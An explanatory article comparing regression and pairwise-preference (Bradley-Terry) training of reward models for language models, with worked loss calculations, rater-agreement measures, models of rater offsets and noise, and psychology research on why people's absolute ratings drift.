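# Regression and classification framings for reward models, and why consistent absolute scoring is hard

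## How a reward model gives a score, and the two ways to train one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models as a stand-in for human judgment. They train the reward model on people's judgments of a limited sample of responses, then use it to score as many new responses as they need.

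Developers usually train a reward model in one of two ways. In the regression framing, raters grade each response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, and the model learns to predict the grade. In the classification framing, raters usually pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to predict the pick. Which framing works better depends partly on whether people can give absolute scores consistently. An absolute score, or rating, is a number given to one response without naming another response to compare it with.

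### What the score is for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, a family of models built on OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. Labelers then ranked sets of model outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The 31,000 prompts used in this step had no human labels, so the reward model was the only measure of quality.

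*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses for the score. Developers can sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. They can also discard low-scoring responses before training another model on the rest. Best-of-n only requires scores that put responses to the same prompt in the right order, but a filter that keeps everything above 3.5 requires 3.5 to mean roughly the same thing from one prompt to the next.

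### From text to a number

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and an output layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers take off that output layer and put a much smaller one in its place, with a single output. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, gives the formula:

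r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h_last is the hidden state at the last real token, w holds one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and b is a constant. The model multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The resulting score has no upper or lower bound.

The last token matters because each position in these language models uses only the tokens up to that point, so only the final position can draw on the whole response. The model also produces outputs at earlier positions, but the standard recipe discards them, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. The design is also used beyond text. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a single-number scorer trained on preference pairs as standard for models that handle both images and text.

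The score gets its meaning from the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize, rather than from this architecture. In *CRISP*, the output layer starts with random weights, so a score of 2.7 before training is noise. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained regression models and comparison-based models from the same language model, with the same kind of linear layer applied at the end of the response, but with different labels and losses.

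### Regression: predicting the rating

For the regression models, annotators rated each response on a Likert scale, a rating scale with a few ordered steps, here five. They rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. Wang and colleagues trained one model with five outputs, one per attribute, and another that predicted helpfulness alone. For a single output, with s as the human rating, the loss on one response is the squared error:

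(r(x, y) − s)²

Suppose a rater scores a response 4 and the model predicts 3.2. The error is 0.8, and the loss is its square, 0.64. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction rises towards 4. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, so a prediction of 2.4 would give a loss of 2.56.

A regression score is easy to read because it is in the units of the rating scale. On the sample scale in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), 3 means "okay" and 4 means "good", so a prediction of 3.2 means a little better than okay. However, the loss treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and one rater's 4 as equal to another's. Ordinal models, covered later, drop the first assumption.

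### Classification: predicting the preference

The classification framing starts from a comparison, a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. In its original form each competitor i has a positive strength p_i, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r_i, and dividing top and bottom by the winner's strength, turns this into

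P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. In a sports ranking each player's score comes from that player's own matches. A reward model has to score responses that no one has ever compared, so it replaces the separate scores with a single function of the text, r(x, y). With y_c for the response that the rater chose and y_r for the one that the rater rejected, the loss on one pair is

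−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives a 69% probability to the rater's actual choice. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 with the natural logarithm. If the rater had chosen the other response, to which the model gives a 31% probability, the loss would have been about 1.17. A model that scored both responses equally would have a loss of about 0.69 whichever one the rater chose.

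The number 0.8 appears in both worked examples but means something different in each. In the regression example, it is the error, which training tries to reduce to zero. In the Bradley-Terry example, it is the gap between the two scores, which predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response by odds of about 2.2 to 1. Training on that pair alone would widen the gap without end, but votes for the other response limit it. If 69% of raters prefer one response and 31% the other, the loss is smallest when the gap is 0.8. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. This matters a lot when raters use the scale differently.

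The method extends to comparisons of more than two responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses and trained the model to give that pick a high probability among the four. With two responses, their formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

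A Bradley-Terry reward model trains on pairs but scores each response alone. During training, the model processes each response in a separate run, and the loss then subtracts one score from the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses this to save computation, since nine runs are enough for all 36 pairs among nine responses. Some other models read two responses together and pick the better one, and Liu and colleagues reserve the term "pairwise" for those. Such a model would need 120 judgments to compare every pair among 16 candidates, whereas a Bradley-Terry model needs 16 scores. Once trained, a Bradley-Terry model takes in one response and outputs one number, as a regression model does, but a Bradley-Terry score of 1.2 doesn't correspond to a step on any rating scale.

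### Three meanings of "classification"

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, describes reward-model training as training a classifier to predict human preference. The two classes are "the first response wins" and "the second response wins". This is pairwise classification, and "classification" alone refers to it from here on.

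Pointwise classification sorts a single response into a class, most often good or bad. It is common in domains such as mathematics, where answers can be checked. The label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model outputs a probability p that the answer is correct. The loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so a model that gives 0.8 to a correct answer has a loss of about 0.22. The output is absolute because it can be interpreted without comparing the answer to another. An output of 0.8 means that about eight in ten such answers should be correct.

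A model can also classify a response by rating, with a separate output for each possible rating. On a scale of 1 to 5, it would give five probabilities instead of one predicted rating. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes discrete ordinal ratings among the forms a reward can take, along with continuous values and written judgments that are later mapped to numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar model that labels each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect.

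The words "regression" and "classification" in the names of methods and software are a poor guide to how a reward model is trained. Statisticians can write the Bradley-Terry model as a logistic regression, which predicts classes despite its name. Programmers commonly build reward models with a software component whose name contains "sequence classification", but it returns a single unbounded number and works equally well for regression on ratings.

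### The form of the label and the form of the loss

Developers decide separately what kind of feedback to collect from raters and what loss to minimise. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists three ways to collect feedback: people can select the better of two outputs, rate each output, or rank a set of outputs. Each kind of label suits one loss directly, but developers can convert the labels to use a different loss.

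| What raters record | Loss that uses it directly | Conversion to another loss |
|---|---|---|
| A rating for each response | Squared error | Pair a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one and use the Bradley-Terry loss |
| A choice between two responses | Bradley-Terry loss | Mark the winner 1 and the loser 0 and use binary cross-entropy |
| A right-or-wrong mark for each response | Binary cross-entropy | Pair a right answer with a wrong one to the same prompt and use the Bradley-Terry loss |

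Researchers have used all three conversions. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains ratings, and developers turn these into pairs by matching the top-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In the other direction, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) proposes training ordinary binary classifiers on preference data. It argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to do this.

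Converting ratings into preference pairs can lose information. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that pairs derived from ratings made comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that annotators have different expectations when they rate responses one at a time than when they compare them. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness, making the difference between their ratings zero, even though one is visibly better. In their data, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Those preferences would be missing from the training data of a model trained on converted ratings, and the resulting weakness would come from the ratings rather than the Bradley-Terry loss.

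A numeric label can also express a comparison instead of an absolute score. Many projects ask raters to compare two responses on a Likert scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", then record the answer as a single digit that describes the pair. Most developers keep only which response the rater preferred and discard how strongly, though some losses use both.

### Measuring whether raters agree

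Claims about consistency need a measure. Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same item the same label, and intra-rater agreement is how far one rater gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. The simplest measure of either is the percentage of matching labels, but that percentage depends heavily on how many options there are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

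kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When agreement is corrected for chance, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected from chance. Ziegler and colleagues labeled some of their own data and agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. Random guessing would give 25%, so the corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement is 50% for a choice between two responses, their corrected figure is (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.45. The raw percentages differ by more than twelve points, but the corrected figures are nearly equal.

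Both calculations simplify kappa by assuming that guesses fall evenly across the options. The full version calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, which makes a large difference when some labels are much more common than others. If two raters each mark 90 of 100 responses as acceptable, they would agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is only 0.11.

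Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, which suits a choice between two responses but is harsh on ratings, where 3 against 4 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each mismatch by the square of its distance, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 3 against 4. A weighted figure for ratings therefore can't be compared directly with a plain figure for comparisons, even though both have a maximum of 1. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right, since two people with the same bias will agree very well.

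### The usual case for comparisons

Most developers train on comparisons and treat ratings, if they collect them, as supplementary information, usually because people find it easier to be consistent when they compare. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) relays the argument that a rater's sense of what a given number means can drift. It also tentatively relays the argument that a relative question might be quicker and easier to answer.

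An early argument for comparisons in the reward-model literature appears in a footnote to the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. In early experiments they found it hard for people to give "consistent fine-grained quantitative distinctions" when asked for an absolute number, and in experiments on synthetic tasks comparisons proved "almost as useful". The footnote gives no figures for either finding. The word "almost" implies that a reliable absolute number is slightly more useful than a comparison, as one would expect, since two ratings give the size of a difference as well as its direction. On this account, the argument for comparisons depends on people's numbers being unreliable.

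## What each training loss can recover when raters use the scale differently

People's numbers can be unreliable in two ways. One rater may mark everything a point higher than a colleague does, and a single rater may give the same response a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Friday. A simple model keeps these apart:

score = true quality + rater offset + noise

The rater offset is the amount by which one rater scores everything higher or lower than others do, and the noise is a separate random error in each score. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, use a slightly more general model, in which a rater's bias can differ from one response to the next. They attribute the bias to personality and past experience, and the noise to rating being tedious and difficult.

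### How often two scores give the wrong order

Suppose response A is truly half a point better than response B, and that the noise and the raters' offsets are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, respectively. These values are illustrative.

If one rater scores both responses, the same offset appears in both scores and drops out when we subtract one from the other. That leaves the true gap of 0.5 plus the difference between two noise terms. The variances of independent errors add, so this difference has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The scores come out in the wrong order when the noise outweighs the gap:

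P(wrong order, same rater) = Φ(−0.5 / 0.71) ≈ 0.24

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If different raters score the two responses, their offsets don't cancel. The variance rises to 0.5² + 0.5² + 1² + 1² = 2.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.58:

P(wrong order, different raters) = Φ(−0.5 / 1.58) ≈ 0.38

Guessing would produce the wrong order 50% of the time. Most of the errors in the second calculation come from the offsets, since even raters with no noise would produce the wrong order 36% of the time.

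Averaging the scores of n separate raters for each response reduces the variance by a factor of n. Matching the 24% that one rater achieves with two scores therefore takes five raters per response, or ten scores in all.

The same arithmetic applies when developers convert ratings into preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss can't remove the offset between raters when a pair's two ratings came from different people, so 38% of such pairs would rank the two responses in the wrong order. Pairing only ratings by the same rater would reduce this to 24%.

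### What regression and Bradley-Terry training learn from such labels

A reward model learns from thousands of ratings, so errors in single pairs can average out. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average rating. If a project assigns raters to responses at random, that average is the true quality plus the mean offset of all the raters, which is the same constant for every response. Regression then recovers true quality up to that constant. The offsets only add noise, but they raise the variance of each rating from 0.25 to 1.25, so regression needs about five times as many ratings for the same precision.

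If raters aren't assigned to prompts at random, their offsets can also bias the model. Suppose the rater who handles all the medical prompts scores answers a point too low. The model then learns to score medical answers a point too low, and more ratings from the same person reinforce the error.

A rater who compares two responses applies the same standard to both, so the rater's offset cancels no matter which prompts they handle. But Bradley-Terry training recovers quality on a scale that depends on the noise. Suppose a rater always picks the response that seems better at that moment. With the values above, the rater picks the truly better one 76% of the time, and the loss is smallest when the scores differ by log(0.76 / 0.24), or about 1.15. If the noise is halved, the rater picks correctly 92% of the time and the score difference grows to about 2.5, although the true gap is still half a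 point. A large difference between two Bradley-Terry scores may therefore mean that one response is much better, or only that raters can easily tell which is better.

### Differing scale widths, and what standardising repairs

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. We can add this to the model by multiplying true quality by a separate width for each rater. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives an example in which one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 are equivalent to another's 0.1 and 0.9, so the second reviewer's gap is eight times as wide.

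The usual fix is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Suppose a lenient rater averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a strict rater averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A 4.5 from the lenient rater and a 4 from the strict one both become 1. This corrects both the offset and the width if the raters saw responses of similar quality. If one rater happened to receive the best responses, standardising would mark those responses down.

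Standardising also requires enough scores from each rater. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is as before, the mean of n scores estimates the rater's offset with a typical error of about √(1.25 / n). This is 0.11 with 100 scores but 0.79 with two, which is nearly as large as the offsets. Wang and Shah raise the same problem and quote John Langford, program chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who experimented with normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

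Shifting or stretching the ratings cannot correct every distortion. Ji and colleagues consider raters whose average score is a curved function of true quality. In their worked example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the average rating is its square, so qualities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 receive average ratings of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Two equal steps of 0.4 in quality become steps of 0.24 and 0.56 in rating. The ratings still preserve the order of the qualities, which is all a comparison records.

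Wang and Shah prove that scores can be more useful than rankings even when we know nothing about how raters distort the scale. In their simplest case, two reviewers are randomly assigned one item each to score. Rankings offer no information because neither reviewer sees both items, and always choosing the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. Their method does beat guessing, by choosing the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap d between the scores, for example (1 + d/(1 + d)) / 2.

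Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer is assigned the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the method is right 72% of the time. If the lenient reviewer is assigned the worse item, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the method is right 36% of the time. On average it is right 54% of the time. The method beats guessing on average however the reviewers distort the scale, as long as each gives better items higher scores.

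The four-percentage-point gain is small, and Wang and Shah have careful work such as peer review in mind. They note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, a person's scores may not even be consistent with that person's rankings. Large annotation projects probably fall between peer review and quick crowdsourcing.

The theoretical case for comparisons also assumes that they are less biased than ratings. Ji and colleagues derived guarantees for systems that learn to choose actions from ratings or from preferences. The guarantee for preferences was better when the ratings were extremely biased, but preferences had no provable advantage when both kinds of label could be equally biased and noisy. Ji and colleagues take the practical success of preference-based training as a sign that people's comparisons are less biased. That inference is reasonable, but the success has many other causes.

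### Terms that depend only on the prompt

If one rater scores every response to a prompt, that rater's offset shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it looks like a property of the prompt in the data. Such shifts affect the two losses very differently.

Suppose we add a number c(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to the reward of every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same because it depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so scores of 6.2 and 5.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. But squared error changes from (r(x, y) − s)² to (r(x, y) + c(x) − s)², where r(x, y) is the predicted reward for response y and s is the rater's score. If a model correctly predicts ratings of 4 and 3, its loss is zero, and adding 5 to both predictions raises the loss to 25 on each.

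Sports rankings also leave a constant undetermined, but only one for the whole league. Fang and colleagues explain that statisticians usually fix it by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one competitor's score to zero. A global ranking also requires a chain of comparisons linking every competitor to every other. Raters of language-model responses normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain links different prompts, and each prompt has its own undetermined constant. A trained reward model still gives each prompt's scores some level, because it uses the same weights for all prompts, but the comparisons can't be used to check that level.

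This is harmless when the score is used to choose among responses to one prompt, as in best-of-n. It is also harmless for the optimum of the usual reinforcement learning objective, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note from earlier work. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model π_ref, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

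π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, exp(c(x) / β). The factor disappears when we rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The prompt-specific offset c(x) matters when someone uses scores across prompts. Suppose two responses to different prompts deserve a 3 and a 4, but the model adds 1 for the first prompt and subtracts 1 for the second. The scores are then 4 and 3, so a filter set at 3.5 keeps the wrong response. Average scores can fairly compare two language models on the same set of prompts, because c(x) cancels, but not on different sets. Developers can remove c(x) by subtracting the score of a reference response to each prompt, but the result then measures improvement over the reference, and references may differ in quality.

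Regression learns a score level for each prompt. That level is useful for filtering if some prompts really do attract worse answers, but not if it only reflects how the people who happened to rate the prompt use the scale.

### Training on differences between ratings

Lee and colleagues studied what happens when developers have numerical ratings and must decide whether to fit them directly or in pairs. Value regression is their name for the regression framing. Value difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt, rated s₁ and s₂, and minimises

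([f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)] − [s₁ − s₂])²

This loss keeps the size of the gap between two ratings and cancels anything that depends only on the prompt. It doesn't correct for how widely raters spread their ratings, so a rater who spreads them twice as widely reports gaps twice as large.

The analysis assumes that the average rating equals f*(x, y) + b*(x), where f* is a function the model can represent and b* is any function of the prompt alone. A rater's offset can serve as b* if the same rater scores every response to the prompt.

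They construct a case in which value regression fails outright. On a scale of 0 to 8, response A deserves a 7 and B a 6 on the first prompt, while A deserves a 1 and B a 0 on the second, so A is always better by one point. But in the training data, B outnumbers A 3 to 1 on the first prompt, and A outnumbers B 3 to 1 on the second. A's average rating is therefore 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.5, and B's is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = 4.5.

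The learner chooses between two functions that both ignore the prompt. One correctly scores A a point above B, at 1 and 0. The other predicts the average ratings, 2.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The averages have a mean squared error of 6.75, against 18 for the correct function, so value regression selects the averages and ranks B higher on both prompts, and more data makes this mistake more certain. Value difference regression finds the correct function as soon as a single prompt has ratings for both responses. With two responses sampled per prompt, the chance that this happens within ten prompts is above 99%.

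The example is deliberately harsh. A language model reads the prompt, so it can learn that some prompts get higher ratings than others when the text gives a clue. But it usually can't tell from the text which rater scored the prompt.

For a model that chooses among a finite number M of functions, Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error in predicted differences. Leaving out constant factors inside the brackets, the bounds are

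value regression: 2ε + [(F² + FR)/n + σ²/N] · log(M/δ)

value difference regression: [F²/n + (σ² + FR)/N] · log(M/δ)

Here n is the number of prompts, N is the total number of ratings, F is the largest score that any candidate function can give, R is the largest possible rating, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The term ε is the mean squared error of the candidate that best fits the true average ratings, which is 6.75 in the example.

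Working with differences removes ε, which more data would not reduce. It also divides FR by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which makes that term 64 times smaller when each prompt has 64 rated responses. The benefit is greatest when R is much larger than F, which happens when ratings vary more between prompts than within them.

But taking the difference between two ratings cancels only prompt-level terms. If a rater likes long answers, the bias depends on the response, so it remains in the difference, just as it would in a direct comparison. Lee and colleagues prove that once errors can depend on the response, there are cases in which every learning method makes serious mistakes, whether or not it uses pairs.

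### Why differences don't always win

For linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias from prompt-level terms but also discards information. Suppose the score is w(1 + a), where w is an unknown weight and a is 1 for one response in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Every rating gives some information about w, but the difference between two ratings does so only when exactly one of the responses is the rare kind, which happens in about 2% of pairs.

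Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off on synthetic data with 200 prompts and eight sampled responses per prompt. The possible responses fell into two groups, and true quality differed only between the groups. For each prompt, they favored one group when sampling and drew from the other with a set probability. They then added a term that depended only on the prompt and varied its size, with true qualities having a typical size of 1. They measured regret, the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the model chose. The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of value difference regression, so a positive number means value difference regression did better.

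| Chance of sampling the less common group | No prompt-only term | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 0.02 | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 0.10 | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.1978 |
| 0.50 | −0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

Without a prompt-only term, value regression did better than value difference regression, but its advantage was tiny unless one group was missing altogether. When the less common group had even a 2% chance of appearing, a prompt-only term of half the typical quality was enough to make value difference regression clearly better. In the top row, the data never contained both groups for the same prompt, so value difference regression could not learn which group was better.

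Developers rarely know in advance how large the prompt-only term is, so Lee and colleagues also mixed the two losses and chose the mixture by testing on held-out prompts. They tested on differences between ratings, because testing on the ratings themselves would favor models that had fitted the prompt-only term. Wherever both groups could appear, the mixture's regret was close to that of the better method.

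The researchers also ran an experiment with language-model responses. They took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and rated the responses with three existing reward models. They trained linear scorers on the small model's hidden states, using 800 of the prompts, and then used each scorer to choose a response to each of the other 200. With 64 or more labeled responses per training prompt, value difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

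We can't conclude much about human raters from these results. A single reward model assigned all the ratings in each run, so there were no differences between raters to cancel. Few annotation projects could afford 64 human ratings per prompt, let alone 512. The pairwise loss was also a squared error on numerical differences, not the logistic loss of Bradley-Terry training, so both methods learned from absolute scores. The experiment does show that pairing can help even when one consistent source supplies every number, but it doesn't identify the reason.

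A smaller experiment used the logistic loss. Lee and colleagues trained scorers to guide a search through the steps of competition mathematics problems, using either numerical estimates of each step's value or preferences derived from those estimates. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 test problems after training on preferences and 15 after training on numerical estimates. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10. They ran the search once per method, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

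### The sizes of the offsets and the noise

How much comparing helps depends heavily on the noise and the offsets, which can't be derived from theory. The next table repeats the first calculation, with a true gap of half a point, for other values of both. Each entry is the chance that two scores put the responses in the wrong order.

| Standard deviation of noise | Same rater | Different raters, offsets of 0.2 | Different raters, offsets of 1 |
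|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 26% | 38% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 40% |

If each rater is consistent but raters disagree about where the scale starts, having one person judge both responses cuts the error rate from 37% to 8%. If each rater is very noisy, using the same person for both responses makes little difference, and standardising the scores would barely help. Direct comparisons have their own error rate, which could be higher or lower than the figures in the "same rater" column. Estimating that rate, the offsets and the noise requires experiments with human raters.

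## Why one person's absolute scores shift

In the calculations above, the noise stood for everything that makes a rater score the same response differently on different occasions. Psychologists have studied this variation for a century, mostly using simple items such as tones and lines. Some of it is predictable, because a person's score for an item depends on the item just before it, the range of items in the set and the person's earlier answers.

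### The origins of comparisons and rating scales

Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He began with the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer. He supposed that each specimen makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at the time. If the average impressions are S₁ and S₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, his law is

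S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

x₁₂ is the share of occasions on which the first specimen won, converted to standard deviations on the normal curve. The term r is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. If r is 0, the equation matches the earlier calculation, in which a gap of half a point and noise of 0.5 gave the wrong order 24% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but uses the logistic function instead of the normal curve.

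A comparison can be more reliable than two scores given on separate days because its two errors can be correlated. Thurstone observed that a person in a generous mood sees a little more merit in both specimens, so the errors rise together and partly cancel in the comparison. When the correlation r is 0.5, the error rate falls from 24% to 16%. But one very fine specimen can also make the other look worse, which makes r negative. At −0.5, the error rate rises to 28%. Thurstone thought this contrast effect was slight for complex items such as handwriting and much stronger for weights and shades of gray.

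Rensis Likert proposed a simpler way to measure attitudes in *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes* (1932). He asked people to rate each statement in a list from 1 to 5, with the ends of the scale marking strong approval and strong disapproval, and added up each person's ratings. Errors in single ratings partly average out. With 20 statements and an independent error of 0.5 in each rating, the average rating has an error of 0.11. Annotators who grade a response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 use the same numbering, but each gives only one rating, so errors can't average out unless the project collects more ratings.

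### How many levels people can tell apart

In an absolute identification task, a person hears or sees one item at a time and names its position in a set, for example "tone 4 of 10". *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (George Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments of this kind. In one, listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more.

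Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely items apart, two are enough for four, and each further bit doubles the number of items. As experimenters add items to a set, the number of bits in people's answers rises at first and then levels off.

| What people judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | about 4 |
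| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | about 10 |

The average across all the qualities he reviewed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels. Poor hearing can't explain the limit for pitch, since widening the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 hardly changed it. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another still couldn't identify all ten in a single series.

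Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because finer steps seemed to add little, and that the results for pitch supported this intuition. But he suspected that the match between these limits and the many other sevens in psychology was a coincidence. His average doesn't show that seven is the right number of steps for rating an essay.

### Judging each item against the last one

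Stewart, Brown and Chater argue in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that people identify items by comparing each one with the one before. In their main experiment, 120 students identified tones from sets of 6, 8 or 10. Each student heard 840 tones and saw the correct answer after every response. On average, their answers carried only 1.26 to 1.52 bits of information about which tone had played, equivalent to telling fewer than three levels apart without error.

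Yet the students could hear the differences between the tones. In only 1.2% of responses did they mistake the direction of the change from the previous tone. When a tone in the ten-tone sets came twice in a row, they identified it correctly the second time in more than 98% of cases. Stewart and colleagues conclude that people lack a stable memory of how each tone sounds, or at least don't use one. In their model, a person judges how far the new tone is from the last one and adds this difference to the last correct answer:

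response = previous correct answer + judged difference + noise

They also describe an earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater in which people identified eight levels of loudness, presented at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous item had less influence on the answer and accuracy fell, as one would expect if people needed the previous item as a reference. If they had been making absolute judgments that the previous item merely biased, accuracy should have improved.

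Brown, Marley and Lacouture dispute the model in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007). They accept that it predicts most of the classic patterns in people's choices but object that it doesn't predict how long the choices take. They also found that people were more accurate after large jumps between items. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement, although it underestimates its size. Two later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* also count against the model.

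Researchers disagree about the mechanism, but much less about whether earlier items affect the answers. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind, except when the task was so easy that people made no mistakes.

### What moves a score

A person's answer usually shifts towards the previous item. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* (2002), Stewart, Brown and Chater give the example of a person who tends to answer "5" when item 6 follows item 1. They also cite a loudness study by Baird, Green and Luce, in which differences in the previous estimate explained two-thirds of the variation in the current one when successive sounds were similar. Items further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

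People's judgments of an item also depend on the range of items in the set. In a 1954 experiment by Garner, people heard a reference tone and had to say which of six other tones were more than half as loud. The range of the six tones entirely determined their answers, so the same tone could be judged above or below half as loud depending on the other five. Even one extreme item can affect how people judge the rest. Lockhead and Hinson asked people to identify three tones at 58, 60 and 62 decibels. Lowering the quietest to 54 made people confuse the other two more often, although those two hadn't changed.

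Scores can also drift over a session, particularly without feedback. Annotators normally don't learn the "correct" rating after each response, so under Stewart and colleagues' model they would base each rating on their previous one and carry over any error in it. If each rating adds an independent error of 0.3 points, the typical error after 25 ratings is 0.3 × √25, or 1.5 points, unless the ends of the scale limit it.

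Stewart and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials with ten tones, switching feedback on and off every 20 trials. With feedback, the current tone accounted for 1.23 bits of the information in the response, and the previous response for 0.05. Without feedback, the tone's contribution fell to 0.73 bits and the previous response's rose to 0.82. In an experiment by Mori and Ward, people's answers also depended more on their previous response when they got no feedback, even though the researchers kept accuracy the same in both conditions.

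People keep some absolute sense of the items, which should limit the drift. When Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of a whole set from one day to the next, people's answers leaned towards the previous day's scale. So some memory of loudness lasted at least a day, but it made the new answers less accurate.

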